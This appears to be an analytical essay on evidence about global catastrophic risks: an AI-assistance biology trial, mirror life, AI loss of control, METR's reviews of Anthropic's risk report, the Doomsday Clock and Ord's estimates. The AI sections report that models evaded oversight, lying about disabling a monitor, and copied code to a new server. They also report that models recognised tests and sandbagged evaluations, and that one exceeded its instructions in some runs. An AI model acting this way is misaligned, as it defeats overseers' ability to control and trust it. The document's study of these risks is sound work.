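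Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

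Participants worked alone on five tasks that served as proxies for the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues declared in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

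Other results leaned towards AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five tasks. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in their models declined over the weeks.

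The small number of finishers is the trial's greatest weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Only nine participants finished, so the confidence interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing. The result is fair evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

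Unlike real attackers, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier. But they could work only during the sessions, had just four hours of training in how to use AI, and may have been less determined than an attacker.

These findings cannot establish how much later models would help a novice. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial, and companies have since replaced every model the participants used. Many of those models' errors were in work that required exact technical detail, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems do better at such work. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

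Evidence from other studies is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe early experiments that found little or no benefit from AI, and a later one in which models without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. He was defending the company's safety record in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). His summary is more recent than the studies Bengio and colleagues describe, but it is weaker evidence than a published trial.

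Better trials would help only up to a point, because testing weapons work directly could break national laws or the 1972 treaty. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, and governments classify much of the other relevant data. Bengio and colleagues also report continuing disagreement over whether AI helps novices or experts more. A trial on novices can't resolve this, and if the FBI was right, the sender of the anthrax letters was an expert.

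### Handedness and the case against mirror life

No mirror organism exists, so researchers cannot test mirror life even indirectly. The argument that it would be dangerous comes from a hazard analysis, in which scientists reason from known biology about what such an organism would do.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms, joined in the same order. They interact identically with anything that has no handedness, but differently with other handed molecules. For example, one form of the compound carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the scent receptors in the nose are also handed.

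Some of the scientists behind the warning about mirror life explain in Think Global Health that life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars, including those in DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. A few scientists had hoped to create one, partly out of curiosity and partly because it might make mirror molecules for use as medicines.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to that effort. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science*, supported by a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Nobel laureates (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) and some researchers who had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

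They first argued that mirror bacteria could find enough food to grow. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness. They judged that living hosts and the wider environment contain enough of these nutrients.

They then considered infection. Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of handed molecules. For a full response, immune cells must also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, but the enzymes that cut them barely work on mirror proteins. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply in the body with much less resistance. Many antibiotics would also fail, because they are handed and fit only ordinary bacteria.

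Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators limit populations of ordinary bacteria. Viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in mirror cells, and predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water, infect many kinds of animals and plants, and repeatedly reinfect people. New drugs might save some patients, but it would be impossible to treat every wild plant and animal.

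The steps have different amounts of experimental support:

| Step | What experiments or observations show | What the authors had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could make a mirror cell | Chemists can make individual mirror proteins and mirror DNA | Time and money would overcome the remaining obstacles |
| It could feed itself | Ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients without handedness | It would grow fast enough in a body or in the wild |
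| Immune systems would largely miss it | Enzymes barely digest mirror proteins; animals given mirror proteins tend to make few antibodies; people born with certain immune defects get severe infections | Several defences would fail together, and infections would often be fatal |
| Viruses and predators would not control it | Viruses depend on handed molecules to infect bacteria and copy themselves | Predators would not adapt in time |
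| It would spread worldwide | Invasive species and the amphibian fungus have crossed continents | Mirror bacteria would spread in a similar way |

Immune evasion and resistance to viruses and predators rest largely on one premise, that handed molecules fail to recognise or process their mirror images. If that premise holds in one case, it probably holds in the others. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance that all of them are true. Five independent steps that were each 70% likely, for example, would have only a 17% chance of all being true.

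The premise is well supported, but the growth rate is easier to doubt. A mirror bacterium that could use only a fraction of the available food might grow slowly enough for even a weakened immune response to keep up with it. Experiments with ordinary bacteria provide some evidence on this, but they can't reproduce a mirror infection.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that a mirror cell was at least a decade away and would require heavy investment and major technical advances. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. The estimated date is less certain than the biology because it depends on how many people work on the problem and how good their tools are.

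### Critics and official responses to the mirror-life warning

Some chemists worried that the warning would damage useful research. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror proteins, argued in 2025 that mirror bacteria are still a long way off and that fear of them should not stop work on mirror molecules. These molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good drugs. Adamala and colleagues did not propose banning individual mirror molecules, so the two sides disagree mainly about how soon the danger could arise and at what point before creating a living cell research should stop.

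Other doubts concern the organism itself. Bacteria bred in laboratories often do badly in the wild, and a mirror cell would face competitors that have had billions of years to adapt. Its makers could also try to build in safeguards, such as a dependence on something found only in the laboratory. The authors replied that researchers could not count on such safeguards, because they might fail or someone might remove them. The first cell might well be feeble, but others could then make hardier versions.

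Since the warning, discussion at scientific meetings has mostly shifted from whether to make a mirror cell to where the limits should be. After a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California in February 2025, some participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists and policy specialists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells.

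These recommendations have no legal force. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents however they are made, so it would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but it allows peaceful research. A civilian laboratory could therefore try to make a mirror cell without violating the treaty. Apart from the science, the main obstacle is funders' refusal to pay for the work.

The scientists writing in Think Global Health judged that the potential benefits of mirror life do not outweigh the dangers, and other methods can produce mirror molecules for medicine. If little would be lost by stopping, even a small chance of an irreversible disaster is enough reason to stop, so the case for holding back doesn't depend on a precise probability. Ranking mirror life against nuclear war, however, requires an estimate of how likely such a disaster is, and a ranking published in 2026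 left mirror life out.

### AI misuse and loss of control

Misuse of AI and loss of control over it call for different safeguards. In cases of misuse, the system does what somebody asks, such as helping with a biological weapon. A company can try to prevent this by making the model refuse such requests and by watching for suspicious users. If control is lost, the system itself may work against these measures.

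Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others reject the whole scenario.

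Experiments provide evidence on the first condition. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied code to a new server after researchers had presented that code as the model's own. Bengio and colleagues found that such behaviour was still rudimentary. Models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they couldn't work independently long enough to sustain an escape.

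Their report came out in February 2026, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This makes February's evidence less reassuring, although completing such tasks does not amount to being able to escape human control.

Evidence about whether AI models are inclined to behave badly is harder to interpret, because researchers often set up the situation to provoke bad behaviour. Some evidence has come from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which a model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

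### How much a clean test result can prove

A test can prove that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, partly because the testers may not have asked in the right way. Bengio and colleagues give examples from computer security, where outsiders reportedly got some models to do more than they had in pre-release tests by giving them better supporting software.

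Sample size also limits what tests can show, and the arithmetic is the same as for years without a nuclear exchange. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in n independent tests, the 5% convention gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the fraction of cases in which it behaves dangerously. After 1,000 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 times a day for a system that performed a million tasks a day.

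Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise that they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even a million passed tests give no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the same worry in March about Anthropic's evidence on an earlier model.

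In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that a company may report good results on alignment benchmarks when training has only taught the model to do well on them. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessment

Developers have started to combine such tests with other evidence in a structured argument that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intend.

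Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knew about was low. It then argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unnoticed by the company, was very unlikely. It based this second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training methods, a review of how it had trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

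Anthropic judged that each of these grounds alone made the misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the four could make a much stronger case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Models' ability to recognise tests might have misled the company about earlier models as well as current ones, and Anthropic listed this kind of awareness among the report's limitations. The company also thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment did exist. Much of the case therefore depends on the models not being misaligned in this way, or being too weak to do much harm if they are.

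METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk as of July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

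Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They thought the risk was low largely because the models were not capable enough, so their review offers little reassurance about more capable models.

METR next examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, which affects every other part of the assessment because faster research brings more capable models sooner and leaves less time to examine them. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models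 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had far more access to confidential data for the November review. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up their work. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to rely partly on METR's judgement, much as they would with a panel of experts.

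Comparisons between AI companies are at an early stage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An assessment of AI as a global threat would have to cover all serious developers, including any that refuse to take part.

### How well the evidence keeps

Hong and colleagues measured an effect and gave an interval around it. Their result is the most precise number in this evidence, and other researchers could repeat the trial. However, it covers only one step towards an engineered pandemic and may already be out of date. Estimating the risk from engineered pathogens also requires estimates of how many people would try to start a pandemic, how many already have the skill and how well governments would respond.

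The mirror-life analysis covers much more of the path from creation to catastrophe, but it rests on few measurements. It should also stay accurate for longer. Enzymes and immune systems will work much the same way in ten years, so the estimate of how soon somebody could make a mirror cell is the part most likely to change. This gives governments a rare chance to act before the danger exists.

Even a careful assessment of AI can become outdated within months. METR's November review concerned models from mid-July, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. New tests can cover only existing models, so assessors have to extrapolate to judge the largest risks, which come from systems that nobody has built yet.

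More research will not close all of these gaps, because the most informative experiments are too dangerous to run. Making a mirror cell to see whether it spreads would create the hazard being studied. Giving a powerful AI system the chance to seize control would be similarly dangerous, and a full test of whether AI helps people make a pandemic weapon would require them to try to make one. Any probability for these three threats therefore depends heavily on judgement, even when the laboratory work is good.

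## Panel judgement: the Doomsday Clock

When measurements and models are insufficient, a panel of specialists can agree on a judgement. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and non-profit organisation in Chicago. Its panel considers nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI together and expresses the danger as a time before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the panel moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

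### From one editor to a board of 18

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in 1945. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband was one of those scientists, designed its first magazine cover. She considered using the symbol for uranium, then drew a clock to suggest that little time was left to control atomic weapons. National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* describes how she began with a whole clock face and soon cut it to the last 15 minutes of the hour. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", and every later setting has been a move from that point.

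The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hand in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He talked constantly with scientists and other experts in many countries, but he alone decided on each move until he died in 1973. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, its board of directors then took over. A 2008 vote, described in the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*, split the directors into a Governing Board, which looks after the organisation, and a Science and Security Board, which now sets the Clock.

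The Science and Security Board has 18 members, with backgrounds ranging from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz chairs it. The members meet twice a year and consult colleagues in other fields and a separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates.

Rachel Bronson, a former head of the Bulletin, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time does not come from feeding data into computers. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, she said the Bulletin asks the experts at these meetings to set nuance aside and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same, a task she called "very, very uncomfortable". No member is an expert on every threat, so they have to debate the threats together.

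This procedure has some advantages over a single editor's opinion. A climate scientist can challenge a weapons specialist, and a member who knows a treaty well can correct one who knows it only from news reports. But the board announces only one clock setting, and the public can't tell from the setting alone whether all 18 members supported it or only a narrow majority did.

### What the board means by the time

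In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, called the Clock a metaphor and wrote that it "is not a forecasting tool". The board studies past events and current trends. It looks at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons, the concentration of carbon dioxide and the rate of sea level rise, and at whether governments are keeping their agreements. Benedict compared this to a doctor making a diagnosis from test results and what the patient and family say.

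The comparison with a doctor's diagnosis explains how hard numbers and softer impressions can both count. It is less helpful on what the diagnosis is, because the board gives only a time, not a named condition that others could check. The Bulletin has also never set a severity threshold for midnight, as forecasters do for the outcomes they estimate. When the hand moved in 1953, the magazine wrote of midnight "for Western civilization". Benedict's answers referred to threats that could destroy civilisation and leave the Earth largely uninhabitable, and the 2026 statement refers to catastrophe.

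*Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (Kelvey, 2023) reports a more exact interpretation from Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who suggests treating the time as a measure of how well world leaders are responding to global risks. On this view, the Clock can be closer to midnight than it was in the Cold War even if the world situation is no worse, because there are now more threats and dealing with them takes more cooperation. This interpretation fits the board's explanations better than treating the time as a measure of danger does, because the explanations focus on treaties, summits and failures of leadership.

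The Clock also covers only dangers that people create, because the Bulletin's purpose rests on the belief that people can control what they have made. It excludes asteroids, supervolcanoes and purely natural pandemics, although the board counts weak public health systems.

### Settings that test the meaning

| Date | Setting | The Bulletin's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; Langsdorf's design |
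| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet thermonuclear tests |
| October 1962 | 7 minutes, unchanged since 1960 | No move during the Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test and worries about Iran; climate change considered for the first time |
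| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, with information warfare making both worse |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and collapsing cooperation |

The hand did not move during the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when nuclear war was probably closer than at any other time. According to Benedict, too little was known during the crisis about the circumstances or the likely outcome. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear technology, told Kelvey that a single man set the Clock and the crisis ended before he had a chance to update it. A year later the hand went back to 12 minutes to midnight, the safest setting up to then. Someone who took the Clock for a gauge of immediate danger would conclude that the early 1960s were fairly calm.

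In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bulletin confirmed that the Clock would stay at 100 seconds to midnight, and the board did not move the hand until January 2023. The Clock is a yearly review of conditions, so it can miss a crisis that begins and ends between reviews.

In 1991 the directors argued at length about how far back to move the Clock, and settled on 17 minutes to midnight, the most optimistic setting in its history. Langsdorf had drawn only the final quarter-hour, so the directors were willing to go beyond the original scale when they thought events justified it. The lead article announcing the move was reprinted as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (1991).

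The 2007 change matters more for a combined assessment. Benedict told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that some board members had resisted adding climate change and other technologies because they feared diluting the message about nuclear weapons. The *Chicago Tribune* made the same complaint. She replied that the founders had always cared about dangerous technology in general, and the magazine had indeed run a cover story on global warming in 1978. Board members were still arguing about the addition when Mecklin joined the staff in 2011.

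Since 2007 the Clock has summed up several dangers instead of nuclear danger alone, so its later settings are not comparable with the earlier ones. The claim that the world is nearer to catastrophe now than in 1953 could be true even if the risk of nuclear war had fallen, provided that the newer threats had added enough risk.

The board then began to use smaller steps. It moved the hand by half a minute in 2017, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) was the first to give the time in seconds. In 2025 the board moved the hand by one second, explaining that the world was so near the precipice that even a second should count as a warning of extreme danger. It had moved the hand by five minutes, or 300 seconds, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The board's members are unlikely to think that the events of 1998 were 300 times as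 alarming as those of 2024, so a second cannot have meant the same thing in the 1998 move as in the 2025 one.

### Inside the 2026 statement

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons for the latest move, threat by threat, starting with nuclear weapons.

The board counted three regional conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers and could have escalated: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June. It also described a full-blown arms race, with China adding warheads while the United States, Russia and China modernised the missiles and aircraft that carry them. A planned American missile defence system, Golden Dome, would put interceptors in space. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about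 to expire, and the United States appeared to be considering new explosive nuclear tests. Doubts about American protection had led some allies to consider acquiring nuclear weapons.

Most of the evidence on climate consists of measurements. Carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its pre-industrial level, and 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record. Europe had suffered more than 60,000 heat-related deaths for the third time in four years. The board also wrote that national and international responses had gone from "wholly insufficient to profoundly destructive". None of the last three UN climate summits had emphasised phasing out fossil fuels, and the Trump administration was dismantling American climate policy.

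The main statement is selective because it does not mention that in 2025 the UN Environment Programme lowered its projection of warming under current policies, which was mildly good news even after allowing for its change of method.

The statement's biology section covers mirror life, pathogens designed with AI, state weapons programmes, and the decline of public health in the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) also reports that AI models can design working viruses and that no meaningful step was taken to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in its fiftieth year. The statement describes mirror life as a possible threat to all life on Earth, but suggests that the loss of American public health capacity is "perhaps of most immediate concern", which is the closest the board comes to a ranking.

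The board listed mirror life among the developments that had increased the risk. Scientists had recognised the danger and asked one another not to create a mirror organism, and their warning probably made one less likely. If the board moved the hand partly because of mirror life, it was responding to new knowledge of a danger, which is easy to mistake for an increase in the danger.

The statement's discussion of AI covers the unreliability of language models, their use by the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces, the repeal of an American executive order on AI safety, and the spread of disinformation. It does not discuss loss of control over AI. The board's main concern about AI is that it could make other threats worse, either by being used in nuclear command systems or by making it harder for the public to agree on facts.

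The board likewise wrote that the rise of autocratic governments acts as a "threat accelerant" but is not an existential threat in itself. This is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor.

The Bulletin publishes no weights or separate scores for the threats. The four-second move could reflect nuclear risk alone, one second from each threat, or a large deterioration in one area that outweighed an improvement in another. The board blames a general "failure of leadership", which applies to every threat and so doesn't show how much each contributed. In 2023 the board attributed the move largely to the war in Ukraine, but still gave no proportions.

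This may be deliberate. When readers asked Benedict whether nuclear weapons or climate change was the greater threat, she compared the question to arguing in a burning house about whether smoke or a falling timber is the worse way to die. She added that the threats interact, since scarce water could lead to wars and more nuclear power could spread weapons material. Those are good reasons to work on both, but they do not help a government or a foundation decide how much to spend on each.

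### Can anyone read the scale?

Critics have complained for years that the Clock's time has no unit. The Globe Post (2020) objected to "arbitrary minutes and seconds", and The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* found "nothing particularly" scientific about the Clock. Without a unit, the same move can be interpreted in several ways. UnHerd, a British opinion site, took the 1998 move from 14 minutes to 9 to mean that the world was over a third more dangerous, because that share of the remaining time had gone. If danger is instead proportional to one divided by the time left, it rose by 56%. As a share of a full twelve-hour dial, the hand moved 0.7%. The Bulletin has never endorsed any of these readings.

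The Clock also does not give a probability. The board does make claims about likelihood, although the Bulletin usually replies to critics that it does not make forecasts and so should not be blamed for a catastrophe that has not happened. In two announcements before 2017, the board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high", and in 2026 it repeated its warning that delay raises the probability. It gave no figure or time period in any of these statements, so no later event can show that a Clock setting was wrong.

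The New Statesman (2023) criticised the Clock's narrow range. It compared the Clock, which has never been set further than 17 minutes from midnight, to a risk scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison is about right if the full scale is a day, because 17 minutes is 1.2% of 24 hours. But Langsdorf drew only the last quarter-hour, and the hand has moved across nearly all of it. The criticism is stronger now than it would have been in the 1990s, because every setting since 2018 has been two minutes to midnight or closer.

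Joseph Cirincione, a veteran arms control specialist and a supporter of the Clock, said in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) that he feared it would lose its power so close to midnight. "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" he asked. Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, answered a similar question with "We go until midnight." The board can always make its steps smaller, so it will never run out of room, but smaller steps are harder for the public to understand. Daniel Zimmer, a researcher at Stanford, told Kelvey that it isn't wrong for the hands to stay near midnight if the risks warrant it. He thought people were themselves to blame if they had grown numb to it.

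### The charge of politics

Several critics on the American right think the board's politics determine the clock's setting. In 2022 the Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* contrasted the clock staying put after Russia invaded Ukraine with its moves after Donald Trump's election. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* cited the passage on Golden Dome as proof that the Bulletin now treats American deterrence as a cause of instability.

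Benedict had already answered this charge in 2015. She wrote that human survival is not a political agenda, and that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. The Bulletin's timeline partly supports her. Of the 21 moves up to that point, 13 were towards midnight and 8 away, so "almost as often" overstated the balance. All six moves since then have been towards midnight, and the last move away came in 2010. But simple party bias would not easily explain why six of the eight moves away, including the largest, in 1991, happened under Republican presidents, or why the board moved the hand ten seconds closer under Joe Biden.

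A more serious problem is that the board's criticism of Golden Dome depends on a disputed view of deterrence. Specialists disagree about whether missile defences deter attacks or provoke rivals into building more missiles, and the board took the second view. A panel with different beliefs about deterrence could have studied the same events and left the clock unchanged. The board gives reasons for its setting, and many of them rest on measurements. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank often at odds with the green movement, therefore goes too far in suggesting that the setting may reflect nothing more objective than the board's mood. But the step from those reasons to a time depends on views about politics and strategy that the Bulletin does not set out separately.

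### Slow damage and sudden disaster

The midnight metaphor suited nuclear war, which would begin at a particular moment. It suits climate change less well, and Bronson has conceded that "before" and "after" midnight are much harder to define there. She defended the metaphor, in remarks quoted by the University of Chicago, by saying that the climate has tipping points from which recovery may be impossible, even though people would not feel the full effects for years.

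A second difficulty is that carbon dioxide accumulates. A treaty can reduce the danger of nuclear war within months, so the board can move the hand back. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen every year since continuous measurements began in 1958, and it will keep rising until emissions are close to zero. If the board judged climate by its concentration, it would have a reason to move the hand forward every January, even when governments had done well.

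In practice the board hasn't been that strict. In 2010 it moved the hand back a minute, partly because countries meeting in Copenhagen had agreed to limit warming to 2°C. Emissions did not fall that year. Giving credit for a promise is reasonable if the Clock measures political effort, as Beard suggests, but puzzling if it measures physical danger.

### A symbol to start discussion

The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the annual announcement a publicity stunt that makes the world seem more dangerous than it is. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who once chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, described Pinker's view in a 2020 essay quoted by the blog Brane Space (2020) and agreed that the announcement was a stunt, "and a successful one". He said this was the point, because people would rather not think about nuclear weapons. Fortune (2023) reported accusations that the Clock is a dated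 icon that the Bulletin should retire, since larger organisations such as the United Nations now study the same threats.

The Bulletin's leaders largely accept this description of the Clock and defend its purpose. In the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Bell called it a metaphor for the amount of danger and "a call to action". She asked 404 Media whether a plain statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people. Benedict told Mecklin that communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, where she had worked, "drooled over" the Clock. CNN broadcast live the event at which she relaunched it in 2007, with Stephen Hawking among the speakers. Cirincione thinks it would be foolish to give up a symbol that works, since nobody has invented another that comes close.

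Most of the technical objections lose their force if the clock is meant to start a discussion, because a symbol needs no unit. But the board cannot use its scientific authority to draw attention to the time and then, when asked what the time means, reply that it is only a metaphor. News reports tend to present the new setting as a finding. Readers would do better to treat the time as a headline for the accompanying statement, which contains the assessment.

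### Attempts to test the Clock

Very little research has examined whether the Clock tracks danger or affects anyone's behaviour. The economist Joel Slemrod used the Clock in the early 1980s in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*. He reasoned that people who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save, and added four measures based on the Clock to a standard model of saving in the United States. He found that Americans saved markedly less when the hand was closer to midnight. Slemrod later also used an index of press coverage of nuclear war, and did not regard the tests as conclusive. The hand had moved only about ten times by then, so other changes over the same years could have produced the pattern. He also assumed that the Clock reflected public fear, which would itself need to be tested.

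Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality* describes a 2025 comparison of the Clock's settings with American health records. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that deaths from suicide, substance disorders and accidental injuries were higher when the Clock stood closer to midnight. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* warns that correlation is not causation. This warning matters a great deal here because the hand has moved mostly towards midnight since 1991, and American deaths from drug overdoses rose for most of the same period. Any two series that rise together over decades will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

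Comparing the Clock with actual danger is harder still, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. The Clock does not follow the size of nuclear arsenals. It stood at 14 minutes to midnight in 1995, when there were more than 40,000 nuclear weapons, and it is closer to midnight today, when there are roughly 12,000.

No published study appears to have tested whether the Clock changes public concern, although this is its defenders' main claim. Wellerstein says informally that the Clock gets articles written but has never produced public outcry or radical change. A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could give the 2026 statement to two randomly chosen groups, show the Clock to only one, and ask both some weeks later how worried they were and whether they had done anything about it.

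## Forecasts and surveys that put the same question about every threat

The board that sets the Doomsday Clock gives no probabilities, but other assessors estimate how likely each threat is to cause a particular outcome by a particular date. Readers can compare these estimates across threats and, once the nearer dates have passed, check them against what happened. Some come from a single author and others from large panels.

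### Ord's table and other personal estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years.

| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers created by people | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers created by people, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
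| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All threats together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates are for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or otherwise. His figure for nuclear war is therefore the chance of a war from which humanity never recovers, not the chance of any nuclear war or even of one that kills billions. Ord thought survivors would probably recover from a nuclear war, so he ranked the risk far below that from AI.

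The table also leaves out most of the harm that one threat does by making others worse. Ord gave a separate figure for this in an interview, according to Aird's (2020) database of such estimates. He guessed that removing climate change from the next century would reduce total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The top of that range is ten times the climate figure in the table.

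Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude, but other people's estimates differ from his by far more than that. James Fodor, a critic of the book, put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the same century at 0.0002%, about one 17,000th of Ord's figure. Fodor was estimating extinction alone, which explains part of the gap. He added that nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

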